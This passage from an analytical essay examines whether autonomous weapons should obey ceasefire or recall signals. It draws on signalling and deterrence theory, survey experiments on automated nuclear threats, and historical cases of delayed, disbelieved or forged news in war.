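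Both methods have a weakness when the receiver is a machine. A president is penalized for breaking a public promise, but someone who forges her speech is not, so the speech proves something only to a weapon that can verify she gave it. Fleet movements are harder to fake, but they prove less as fleets become cheaper to move. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, argue that autonomous weapons cost little to move and deploy compared with traditional forces. Withdrawing a squadron of unmanned boats is weak evidence of peace if they can be sent back within days at little expense.

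The political scientist Robert Jervis made a similar distinction in 1970. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, he separated signals, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which would take too much effort or sacrifice to fake or are too much a part of the actor's character. A ceasefire announcement is a signal, while tankers returning to a port they had abandoned for months would be closer to an index, because their owners are risking ships and crews on the belief that the fighting has stopped.

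Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices, and an enemy would have reason to manipulate any index that a weapon depended on. If the enemy learns that the weapon stands down when tankers return, it might protect a cruiser by risking only two old tankers. The tankers' return was good evidence while nobody knew the weapon used it, but it becomes another message the enemy can send once the rule is known. Keeping the rule secret would preserve the evidence, but an enemy who sincerely wants peace would then not know how to show it.

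*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one extreme and verifiable disclosure, in which senders may withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. A recall command with sound authentication is close to verifiable disclosure if the enemy lacks the secret keys.

When lying is impossible, silence is also informative. Sobel's example is a pianist, who can prove her skill by playing well but cannot prove that she has no more skill than she shows. If everyone wants to look skilled, the best player performs, then the next best has a reason to perform to avoid being taken for someone worse, and so on. A listener can therefore infer that anyone who refuses to play has little skill. Similarly, a weapon could treat the absence of a valid recall command as a sign that there is no ceasefire, but only while its radio link works. If someone is blocking the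 link, the weapon receives no recall command whether or not there is a ceasefire.

### What the models leave out

Nobody knows the inputs to two decimal places, and small changes in them can reverse the decision. With f at 0.5, a prior of 0.12 instead of 0.10 would lift the posterior above 0.20, and the weapon would stop. The weapon would also stop if a missed abort were judged five times as bad as a false one, because the threshold would drop to about 0.17. Diplomats and naval officers could easily differ by more than that on how bad a sunk cruiser is compared with a day's lost fighting. The formula does not settle their disagreement, but using it requires them to state it before the launch.

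The examples also allow only two states, ceasefire and no ceasefire. A real agreement has a starting time and a limited area, so a weapon could verify that the announcement is genuine and still attack a ship that the agreement protects.

Each calculation treats the encounter as the only one, but wars usually involve many. An enemy who forges ten ceasefires will have trouble getting a real one believed. A weapon that ignores ceasefire signals would then sink that enemy's ships in peacetime, so a government that expects to need the channel has a reason to keep f low. The reason is stronger the sooner the government expects to want peace. It does not apply to an outside hoaxer or to a commander who is about to lose his ship.

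Game theory takes as given what the players want and how they see each other. Snyder reports that Jervis regarded these as what drives behaviour, and that his main finding about decision-makers was that they tend to see what they expect to see. A weapon's prior and training data play the same role as those expectations, and an error in either affects every later calculation. Bayes' rule also assumes that the weapon has interpreted the message correctly. If it misreads "the parties will discuss a ceasefire" as "the parties have agreed a ceasefire", correct arithmetic will still produce a wrong result.

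Much of the work on costly signals concerns threats, where the sender wants to seem willing to fight. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) treats reassurance, in which states try to show that their goals are compatible, as a separate kind of interaction. A ceasefire notice is closer to reassurance than to a threat, so Slantchev's numbers apply to it only by analogy.

Finally, the calculation concerns one weapon, while a navy may send out twenty with identical software. A forged notice that makes one abort would make them all abort at the same time. A navy can do without one submersible for a day, but losing all twenty at once could decide a battle, so a false abort by the fleet may do far more than twenty times the harm of a false abort by one boat. If the harm from a missed abort grows less steeply with the number of boats, the fleet needs a higher threshold for aborting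 than a single boat would.

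## Whether a weapon that can be called off deters less

An owner who can recall a weapon can lose their nerve and recall it too soon. An enemy who expects this has less to fear from the weapon's release, so a working recall command may weaken deterrence. Thomas Schelling's work on coercion contains arguments on both sides.

### The case for a weapon that nobody can stop

Schelling writes in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that nations sometimes bluff, but that they have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the time came to act. Many territories are not worth a war, and an enemy can work that out. One remedy is to give up the ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other has to. *Delegating Destruction*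 (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this image to nuclear weapons. A leader may hold back from a launch that would ruin his own country, but a computer will carry it out unless programmed otherwise.

An automatic trigger removes the decision to start an attack, and leaving out a recall command removes the decision to stop it. Losing the power to stop can deter. In an invented example, a government is considering seizing a neighbour's island, which it values at 15. The neighbour will respond by releasing submersibles that do 10 of damage a week for four weeks unless they are recalled. If the government thinks the neighbour will get scared and recall them after one week, it expects a net gain of 5 from seizing the island. If nobody can recall them, they do 40 of damage and the government ends up 25 worse off.

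A weapon that cannot be recalled also protects its owner from pressure. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself. The owner cannot call off the weapon, so an enemy gains nothing by threatening to bomb the owner's ports until the attacks stop. The enemy also cannot call it off with a forged command.

*Consideration of the use of autonomous, non-recallable unmanned vehicles and programs* (Straub, 2016) examines weapons that cannot be recalled as a deliberate deterrent or threat. It covers hostile software as well as vehicles, and armed groups as well as states. It compares the idea with two precedents, mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers and the Japanese soldiers who fought on after 1945.

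The United States has declined to fit destruct systems to its deployed nuclear missiles, so they are also non-recallable after launch. They deter while they are in their silos, when a president can still decide not to launch. The Japanese holdouts, by contrast, were already in the field. Their persistence could not deter a war that had ended, and their government no longer wanted them to fight. A non-recallable submersible could deter before its release, as the missiles do, but afterwards it resembles the holdouts.

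### What the Soviet Union built

The nearest historical example is Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear command system nicknamed the Dead Hand. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) described a test on 13 November 1984, when US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, this seemingly ordinary exercise was a trial of a system that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if an attack killed or cut off the top commanders.

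Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter as a less automatic system. Once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Perimeter thus relied on outside information, and silence from its own side counted in favour of attacking. The sensors supplied some corroboration, because a communications failure alone would not produce the signs of a nuclear explosion.

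Sources disagree about how much of the decision remained with the officer. *The Dead Hand* (2009) cites declassified interviews with former Soviet officials which suggest that the system may have been fully automatic. Some of those officials doubted its reliability and questioned whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that it has safeguards and falls short of the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, said it entered service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Schwartz and Horowitz think some form of it may still be active.

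Perimeter is poor evidence that irrevocability deters, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. If Yarynich's date is right, the system had been running for about eight years when Blair's article appeared. An irrevocable commitment that the adversary doesn't know about makes a country less safe without deterring anyone. According to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, the Soviet leadership also wanted the system because it eased their fear that a surprise strike could kill them and go unpunished.

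### The promise to stop

The strongest argument against irrevocability, the need for credible assurances, also comes from Schelling, and Leys takes it from him. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling writes that the victim's pain must appear to depend on the victim's behavior.

The political scientist Reid Pauly, interviewed by the Belfer Center, points out that "stop or I'll shoot" implies that the speaker won't shoot someone who stops. He is studying such assurances in the nuclear histories of Iran, Libya, North Korea and South Africa. He chose these cases because he expects credible assurances to be hardest to give there.

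Suppose the government in the example misjudges its neighbour and seizes the island. After a week it has suffered 10 of damage and faces 30 more. If it trusts the neighbour to recall the submersibles in return for the island, it gives up the island, worth 15, to avoid losing 30. If nobody can recall them, it will suffer the further 30 whatever it does, so it keeps the island. The non-recallable weapon was the stronger deterrent before the seizure, but it gives the government no reason to withdraw afterwards.

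A timer does not solve this problem. The government knows when the damage will end, but complying does not change the date. A false alarm that releases the submersibles makes matters worse, because they then harm a government that has done nothing and may well retaliate. Even a government that complies can suffer, as China does in Leys's scenario.

### A weapon that stops on stated conditions

A designer might try to combine the two advantages by programming the submersibles to ignore recall commands and stop only when they detect that the government's forces have left the island. The neighbour could not call them off, and the government could end the damage by withdrawing. If nobody could fake the withdrawal, a government that seized the island would lose 10 in the first week and then withdraw, having gained nothing.

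But the government now gains from faking a withdrawal. Suppose it can try this once, without penalty, after the first week. If the fake works, the submersibles stop and the government keeps the island. Otherwise, it suffers another week of damage and then withdraws.

| Weapon | Government's result from seizing the island | Its best move after the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Recallable, with an owner who will give way after a week | +5 | Keep the island |
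| Non-recallable | −25 | Keep the island |
| Stops only after a real withdrawal | −10 | Withdraw |
| Stops after an apparent withdrawal; fakes work 60% of the time | −5 on average | Fake a withdrawal |
| Stops after an apparent withdrawal; fakes work 90% of the time | +2.5 on average | Fake a withdrawal |

Once the attacks have begun, the government does better to fake a withdrawal than to really withdraw if the fake would work more than 40% of the time. Seizing the island in the first place is worthwhile only if the fake would work more than 80% of the time. At success rates between 40% and 80%, the weapon still deters the seizure, but if deterrence fails for some other reason, the government will try to deceive the weapon before complying.

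The neighbour cannot hide the condition from the government it wants to coerce, but it can choose one that is hard to meet without complying. If the submersibles attack only warships within a few miles of the island, the warships can escape by leaving, which is what the neighbour wants. The submersibles would have to be ready to resume attacking if the warships came back. A ceasefire has no comparable physical sign that the submersibles could check.

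Automated nuclear systems have a similar weakness. Schwartz and Horowitz list hacking among the dangers of these systems, since an intruder might try to start a war between two enemies or prevent one of them from retaliating. If Perimeter worked as they describe, a communications link that only appeared to reach living leaders would have kept it from activating.

A weapon with an ordinary recall command may deter more than the first row of the table suggests, because recall commands sometimes fail. Schelling wrote of threats that leave something to chance. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his illustration of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge. If the neighbour's recall command fails one time in six, the expected damage rises from 10 to 15, which cancels the government's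 gain. The extra deterrence comes with missed aborts, because the same failure can leave the submersibles attacking after both sides want them to stop.

### What British voters and politicians said

Since no government is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments. Their respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

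The first survey, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the British public to different versions. The second, in February 2024, gave about 1,060 people milder wording, which omitted the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might include a human override. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read both versions of the milder text in random order.

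| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Support for crossing Putin's red line | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | Significantly lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Significantly higher | Lower, but not significantly | Significantly higher |
| 117 MPs | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

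In the first survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the human-controlled one. Still, 42% to 47% supported crossing it. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament. In the 2025 version of the paper, explicit threats, whether automated or human-controlled, were more credible and effective than an ambiguous one that did not mention nuclear use, so explicitness mattered as well as automation.

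The results only partly fit the theory that automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable. Only the first survey found clear effects on both belief and willingness to back down. The MPs became less willing to cross the red line, but they did not think a launch was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought an automated threat would be easier to cite when explaining a retreat to voters. The survey tested neither explanation.

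The finding on MPs is also fragile. Nine points in a sample of 117 is a net shift of about ten people. The reported p-value is about 0.02, while a strict correction for testing three outcomes would require a value below about 0.017. Each MP saw both versions, which gives a small sample more statistical power but also makes it easier for the MPs to guess what the researchers were comparing.

Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments varied who decides to launch, but not whether anyone could stop the weapon afterwards, so they do not directly test the effect of recall. The milder wording in the second survey left room for an override, and the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. This would be expected if irrevocability matters, but people were not randomly assigned between the two surveys, and the two results may not differ significantly from each other even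 though only one was significant.

A survey experiment with random assignment can show that a piece of information probably changed respondents' stated attitudes, but it is much weaker evidence of what a cabinet would do. The respondents risked nothing, had no allies to consult and knew that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, persuading the enemy that it is on might be the hardest part. Public opinion can still matter indirectly. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it.

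### Cheap forces and automatic signals

The value of irrevocability also depends on who is threatening whom. Sterbenz and Trager assume that a state is willing to fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds its losses from war. If the prize is worth 10, a strong state with a 90% chance of winning and losses of 2 expects to gain 7 by fighting a weak one. Its threat is believable because it would lose little by carrying it out, so it can keep a recall command without weakening deterrence much.

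If two equal opponents each have a 50% chance of winning and a cost of 20, each can expect to lose 15 by fighting. Autonomous weapons make it less costly to send forces abroad, but the opponent can still destroy cities at home. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect low-cost deployments to convince weak opponents but not strong ones, against whom states will still need costly signals such as putting their own troops in danger. So states are most tempted to make weapons irrevocable when they face an equal, which is also when a missed order to abort could do the most harm.

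Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, propose a form of commitment in which a state fixes how it will signal its resolve before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. A law or an algorithm then carries out the signal, for instance by using up ammunition and equipment without causing casualties. The state can still fight or back down when a challenge comes.

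In one example from their model, a resolved defender values the disputed object at 3 and an unresolved one at 0.8. A challenger who is sure of meeting resistance stays away 40% of the time. An unresolved defender could therefore gain 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 by passing itself off as resolved, so a resolved defender has to give up at least 0.32 to prove that it isn't bluffing. If the rule is fixed beforehand and nobody can break it, an unresolved defender cannot copy the signal, and a resolved one needs to give up only 0.1, the minimum for any visible step.

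When the defender is more likely than not to be resolved, the best rule has a resolved defender do nothing and an unresolved one pay 0.1, which reverses the usual meaning of a costly signal. This saves the state money because it pays only in the less likely case. In the model, fixing the rule in advance leaves the probability of war the same as with ordinary costly signals, whereas large enough penalties for backing down can lock an unresolved state into a war.

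For autonomous weapons, this suggests making the signal automatic and keeping the attack recallable. But it would be hard to convince the enemy that the state will follow the rule. A president whose software is about to reveal her country's weakness has a strong reason to override it, and an enemy who expects her to do so will learn nothing from the signal. The software would also need an accurate measure of the state's resolve, which officials could distort. Sawada and colleagues cite experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz as evidence that people see automated systems as commitments, but those experiments tested an automated threat to launch, not an automated rule for signalling.

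## Past cases of false, late or disbelieved news in war

Long before anyone thought of giving the decision to a machine, commanders had to decide whether to stop fighting because of news that was late, doubtful or forged. Some recorded in logs and journals what they heard, who told them, and what finally convinced them.

### Peace that travelled by sail

American and British negotiators signed the Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812, on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815, a British army attacked Andrew Jackson's lines near New Orleans. The British lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded, captured or missing, and the Americans lost 71. Neither general knew of the signing, so the battle has become the standard example of deaths caused by slow news.

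The Battle of New Orleans is a weaker example than it looks, because the treaty ended hostilities only once both governments had ratified it, which they did on 17 February. The two armies were still legally at war in January, and a weapon that stood down at the words "peace treaty signed" would have stopped 55 days early. Unofficial reports of peace reached New Orleans in February, but Jackson kept the city under martial law until official notice of the ratification arrived on 13 March.

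The negotiators knew that crews at sea would hear of the peace last, so the treaty allowed for the delay. Each side had to return any ship it captured off most of the North American coast more than 12 days after ratification. The period grew with distance, to 90 days in the far southern seas and 120 in the remotest waters. A captain who knew the ratification date could work out his own deadline.

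The American warship *Peacock* met the *Nautilus*, a brig of the East India Company, off Java on 30 June 1815, six weeks after the schedule's 90-day period had run out. The *Peacock*'s captain, Lewis Warrington, had heard of the peace, but he opened fire when the brig's commander refused to lower his flag. Seven people on the *Nautilus* died. Warrington released the brig after its commander produced documents about the treaty.

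### A raider that doubted the newspapers

In June 1865 the Confederate warship CSS *Shenandoah* was hunting American whaling ships in the Bering Sea. On 22 June its officers obtained San Francisco newspapers, dated up to 22 April, which reported that General Robert E. Lee had surrendered his army on 9 April. Emerging Civil War's *Ending The War* (2020) reconstructs from the crew's journals how they interpreted the news.

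Three officers read the same papers but disagreed about whether to believe them. Lieutenant William Whittle judged the report of the surrender false, citing the enemy's "propensities for falsehood". Charles Lining, the surgeon, noticed that the papers printed the letters between Lee and the Union commander, Ulysses Grant, and asked himself how he could help believing them. Midshipman John Mason thought there must be some truth in the reports. One captured whaling captain told them that the war was over, but he had no document to prove it, and he had a strong motive to say so because they were burning ships like his.

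James Waddell, the commander, carried on. Within a week, and without any deaths, he had captured 24 whalers, destroyed 20 of them and sent the other four away with almost 800 prisoners.

His decision was more reasonable than it sounds, because even a reader who believed every word of the newspapers on board could not have concluded that the war had ended. Lee had surrendered only one army, and others surrendered between 26 April and 26 May, after the newest of those papers had gone to press. One paper also carried a proclamation by the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, that the war would go on with new vigour. Software that reads the news would face the same difficulty. It would have to distinguish "Lee has surrendered" from "the South has surrendered", and the papers on board in June 1865 reported only the first.

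Also on 22 June, the British foreign ministry agreed to forward letters in which the Confederate representative in London ordered Waddell to stop his attacks immediately. The letters were to go through consuls in Nagasaki, Shanghai and the Sandwich Islands (now Hawaii), colonial governors and British warships. None reached Waddell. The representative had expected this, but he wanted the attempt on record.

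On 2 August the *Shenandoah* met the *Barracouta*, a British merchant ship 13 days out of San Francisco. That day an officer recorded the fall of the Confederate government in the log, and Waddell ordered the crew to disarm the *Shenandoah*. The *Barracouta*'s newspapers were more recent than the earlier ones and contained more news, including Davis's capture. The people who supplied them were also neutral and gained nothing if the *Shenandoah* stopped, so they were much less likely to offer fake news than a whaling captain about to lose his ship.

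The journals should be read with some caution, because the officers had a strong motive to record their ignorance. Attacks made after the Confederacy had ceased to exist would count as piracy, which was punishable by hanging. Whittle wrote on 2 August that God knew they had been ignorant, but Lining's entry of 22 June makes it harder to say that everyone on board was.

### The lieutenant who waited for his major

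Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, went to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 under orders never to surrender. In October 1945 he and three companions saw a leaflet saying that the war had ended on 15 August. They took it for propaganda, reasoning that nobody would still be shooting at them if the war were over. Around the end of the year, aircraft dropped a surrender order from their own general, Tomoyuki Yamashita, which they studied and judged a forgery. In 1952 they dismissed letters and photographs from their families as a trap, though these, like the leaflet and the order, were genuine.

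Onoda assumed that all of these messages came from the enemy, so he did not treat them as corroboration. He took gunfire as evidence that the war was still on, but police and soldiers were shooting at him because he kept raiding the islanders. An autonomous weapon that treats return fire as a sign of continuing war could likewise keep fighting in response to fire that its own attacks provoked.

A Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda in February 1974 and told him that the war was over. *Final straggler* (Dash, 2015) quotes Onoda as angry that anyone expected him to go home on so simple a statement. He would stop fighting only on the order of Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had given him his last instructions. The government traced Taniguchi, by then a bookseller, and on 9 March he went to the jungle and ordered Onoda to cease operations. Onoda surrendered the next day, more than 28 years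 after Japan did.

This authentication depended on Taniguchi still being alive. The army that had issued Onoda's orders had disbanded and the general he formally served under was dead, so nobody else could have sent a recall command that Onoda would accept. A weapon built for long patrols has the same weakness if only one person or office can stop it.

Onoda may also have known more than he admitted. According to SBS, the historian Beatrice Trefalt says he had access to newspapers on the island and carried a transistor radio. The ghostwriter of his memoir later claimed that Onoda had known the war was over and chose to go on. If they are right, better authentication of the news would not have stopped him. Leys calls the Japanese holdouts essentially harmless, which is fair about the peace between governments but not about Lubang, where islanders have accused Onoda and his men of killing up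 to 30 civilians.

### Explosions that meant "please surface"

On 23 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, instructed the navy to signal Soviet submarines near Cuba to surface and identify themselves. The signals were practice depth charges the size of hand grenades, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The State Department's *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24* (1962) passed on the signalling code for the Soviet government. American ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", perhaps with a sonar message meaning "rise to surface", and the submarine should surface heading east.

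The State Department gave this explanation of the explosions to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. The submarine commanders said in interviews decades later that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012). The explosions were honest signals and came on time, but the commanders had no way to know what they meant.

One of these submarines, B-59, carried a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of its brigade, was on board. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, he recalled days of banging from the grenades, air full of carbon dioxide and temperatures of 50°C or more. Contact with headquarters was unreliable, and the crews followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio. They learned from it that the situation was tense, but not that it was close to war.

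On the night of 27 October, flat batteries forced B-59 to surface among American warships. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights at it and fired more than 300 shells. Standing instructions allowed the captain, Valentin Savitsky, to use conventional weapons if the submarine came under armed attack, so he had to decide whether this was one. Arkhipov said that the first searchlight blinded Savitsky and left him physically unable to give an order. By the time he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the boat.

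In his talk, Arkhipov leaves out his own part and avoids discussing the nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022) reports a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. In Ketov's version, Savitsky believed that war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

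Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio-intercept team, placed the outburst before the submarine surfaced. Mozgovoi (2002), in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, prints his account. In it, Savitsky vows to sink the American ships, then consults Arkhipov and the political officer and decides to surface. Neither Ketov nor Orlov witnessed the exchange on the tower. The popular story that one man's calm prevented a nuclear war therefore rests on second-hand and partly conflicting memories. The confusion is better supported, because Arkhipov, who was there, said that the captain could not at first understand what was happening.

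In two of the three accounts, the crew got a few more seconds to look by accident, because the captain was dazzled or a stairway was blocked. A designer can deliberately build in such a pause before any irreversible action. Delivering the American code to B-59 would have helped the crew interpret the explosions, but the telegram did not mention cannon fire. A captain who had read it would still have had to reconcile its promise of harmless signals with 300 shells.

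### A missing radio programme

Commanders of British missile submarines reportedly treat the absence of messages as information. A submarine on patrol can receive messages but cannot send questions, because transmitting would reveal its position (Arms Control Wonk, 2007). Its commander must therefore be able to conclude, without a message from the prime minister, that the government no longer exists.

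According to The Independent, the historian Peter Hennessy wrote that one of the commander's last checks would be to try to tune in to *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4. If it stayed off the air for "a highly secret number of days", the commander would open sealed orders from a prime minister presumed dead. According to Business Insider, Hennessy put the number at three days. Forces News calls the broadcast one check among others.

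No published procedure confirms any of this. Gower (2020) notes that every part of Britain's current nuclear command arrangements was secret until 2008, when the government released some of them for a BBC programme, *The Human Button*. Forces News also mentions a report that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004 when Radio 4 went off the air for 15 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with a test lasting several days, unless "alert" meant only that crews paid closer attention.

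Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2023) lists ordinary reasons for silence, such as a storm, a power failure, a broken receiver or poor reception. Waiting several days rules out some of these much better than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary causes make the programme inaudible on one morning in 100. If the failures are independent, three silent mornings in a row will happen by chance once in a million. If the receiver breaks and stays broken, the chance is still about one in 100, because the second and third mornings repeat the first. The commander can separate the two cases by trying other stations, which is presumably why the radio check is not the only check.

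Silence counts towards a launch here, as it does in the Soviet Perimeter system, but it only leads a person to read a letter. Silence on a weapon's own radio link is weaker evidence, because jamming that link is far easier than taking a national broadcaster off the air for days.

### Forgeries that traders and soldiers received

Financial markets reacted to one of the two best-known recent forgeries, while an army did not react to the other. Early in the afternoon of 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the American news agency Associated Press posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones share index fell by about 1% in roughly two minutes. The agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility for the hack.

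Price records do not show who sold. Many observers blamed programs that scan headlines and other programs that sell when prices drop. The speed of the fall makes that plausible, though people were trading as well. The account was real, so the report would have passed a check of the sender's identity. A search for a second source would have found no confirmation, because reporters in the White House had heard no explosion. A weapon that held its fire for five or ten minutes while it looked for a second source would have outlasted the episode, but one that stood down permanently on the first report would have stayed down after the episode ended.

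On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a fabricated video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms. Hackers also put the message on the website and news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. Zelensky answered with his own video the same day, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, removed the fake. No Ukrainian unit is known to have obeyed the message.

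The fake video may have failed for at least three reasons. It was crude, with a head that sat badly on the body and a voice that sounded wrong. The government had warned the public two weeks earlier to expect such a video. Soldiers also take orders to surrender from their officers rather than from television. Video forgery has improved so much since 2022 that people can no longer rely much on fakes being crude. A weapon would have the same protection as the soldiers if its designers let only commands from its own side stop it, but it would also not stop for true reports that came by another route.

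### Two ceasefires and several starting times

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. According to India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, the officers who direct the two armies' operations spoke by telephone at 3:35 pm Indian time on 10 May and agreed to stop all firing at 5 pm. President Donald Trump made the agreement public about half an hour after that deadline, in a post announcing a "full and immediate ceasefire". Misri made his statement after Trump's post.

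The telephone call that settled the ceasefire was private, so anyone relying on the news learned of the ceasefire after it had begun. India's foreign minister described the agreement as an "understanding" on stopping military action, so software that searched official Indian statements for the word "ceasefire" might have missed it. That evening explosions sounded over Srinagar, and each government accused the other of violations. Eight days later, the Indian army corrected reports that the arrangement was about to expire, saying it had no end date.

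The 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Iran was less clear. Shortly after 6 pm in Washington on June 23, Trump announced that both countries had agreed to stop fighting in about six hours, with Iran stopping first and Israel 12 hours later. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied in a post a few minutes after 4 am in Tehran that no agreement existed, but that Iran did not intend to continue fighting if Israel stopped by 4 am.

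| Statement | When the fighting should stop, in Tehran time on 24 June |
|---|---|
| Araghchi's offer | 4:00 am, for both sides |
| Trump's first post | About 7:30 am for Iran, about 7:30 pm for Israel |
| Trump's later post that the ceasefire was "now in effect" | Soon after 8:30 am, for both sides |

An Israeli weapon that followed the American president's first post could have kept attacking for 11 hours after it should have stopped under his last one. None of these statements was forged. Israel's government confirmed its agreement that morning, and Israeli forces had to follow orders based on that decision, regardless of what the president had written.

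Israel then accused Iran of firing missiles after the ceasefire had begun and sent aircraft to bomb Tehran. Iran denied the accusation. Trump publicly demanded that the pilots turn back and telephoned Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The aircraft struck one radar site, and Israel called off the rest of the attack. The recall worked because the pilots had a radio link to commanders they trusted, which neither the *Shenandoah* nor Leys's submersible had.

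### What carries over to machines

| Case | What reached the fighters or traders | Type of error | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, 1815 | Nothing about the signing | None under the treaty | Ratification |
| *Nautilus*, 1815 | True news of peace | Missed abort | Treaty documents |
| *Shenandoah*, 1865 | True but incomplete news from enemy ships; the recall letters never arrived | Missed abort | Fresh newspapers from a neutral ship |
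| Onoda, 1945–74 | True messages that he took for forgeries, by his account | Missed abort | An order in person from his former commander |
| B-59, 1962 | Real signals without their code | Signal nearly mistaken for an attack | A closer look |
| Associated Press, 2013 | A forged report from a real account | False alarm in a market | Denials within minutes |
| Zelensky video, 2022 | A forged order to surrender | Attempted false abort that failed | The president's denial |
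| India and Pakistan, 2025 | A public announcement after the start | Disputed violations | Further contact between the armies |
| Israel and Iran, 2025 | Conflicting starting times | Disputed violations; one attack mostly called off | An order from the pilots' own side |

In most of the wartime errors, people who were fighting missed real reasons to stop, and no one in these cases laid down arms because of a forgery. The clearest case of a successful forgery was in a market where programs made many of the trades. The wartime cases give some support to the idea that people at war trust news too little. One hoax is weak evidence that machines are too trusting, and the programs' owners had built them for speed.

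The sample is also badly skewed. These cases are famous because they went wrong, nearly went wrong or made a good story. Thousands of units have received a ceasefire order on time and obeyed it, but they are rarely written about. The same bias affects cases that ended well. People remember Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who distrusted a false missile warning in 1983, because he turned out to be right. Other cases may be missing because an army that fell for a forged message may prefer to keep it secret. The cases therefore show that each kind of failure can happen, but not how often, so a designer cannot use them to set the rate of fakes in a Bayesian calculation.

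Some of the causes were human and would not affect software. Whittle feared for his family and his country, Onoda was influenced by pride and perhaps guilt, and Savitsky had spent days in foul air at 50°C. But software would have faced the same late letters, missing code and true but incomplete newspapers, because those faults lay in the information and the channels that carried it.

Software also lacks some of the abilities that helped people in these cases. Lining had no training in authenticating newspapers, but he could reason that a forger was unlikely to have invented the letters between Grant and Lee. Onoda could tell Suzuki what proof he would accept, so his government could work out what to provide. A weapon that rejects a genuine recall command may give its owners no indication of what proof it would accept.

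## Experiments with language models given false or conflicting reports

A weapon that stops because of a news report or a diplomatic statement needs software that can read one, most likely a language model. A language model can recognise that an "understanding", such as India's with Pakistan in 2025, may be a ceasefire, which a simple search for the word "ceasefire" cannot do. It can also work across languages. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, says in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that a chatbot once found him a refutation, available only in Turkish, of a conspiracy theory. Armed forces already use AI systems for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026).

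Researchers have tested language models on consumer questions, on ordinary news and in simulated crises. Each test differs from an autonomous weapon's task but includes part of it.

### Searching, judging and deciding

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so on its own it has no information about later events, such as a ceasefire declared yesterday. Developers therefore pair it with a search program, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The program searches a collection of documents, which may be the whole web, for the few that best match a question such as "Is a ceasefire in force in the South China Sea?" The model reads these documents, determines what they claim and which to rely on, and then gives an answer or chooses an action.

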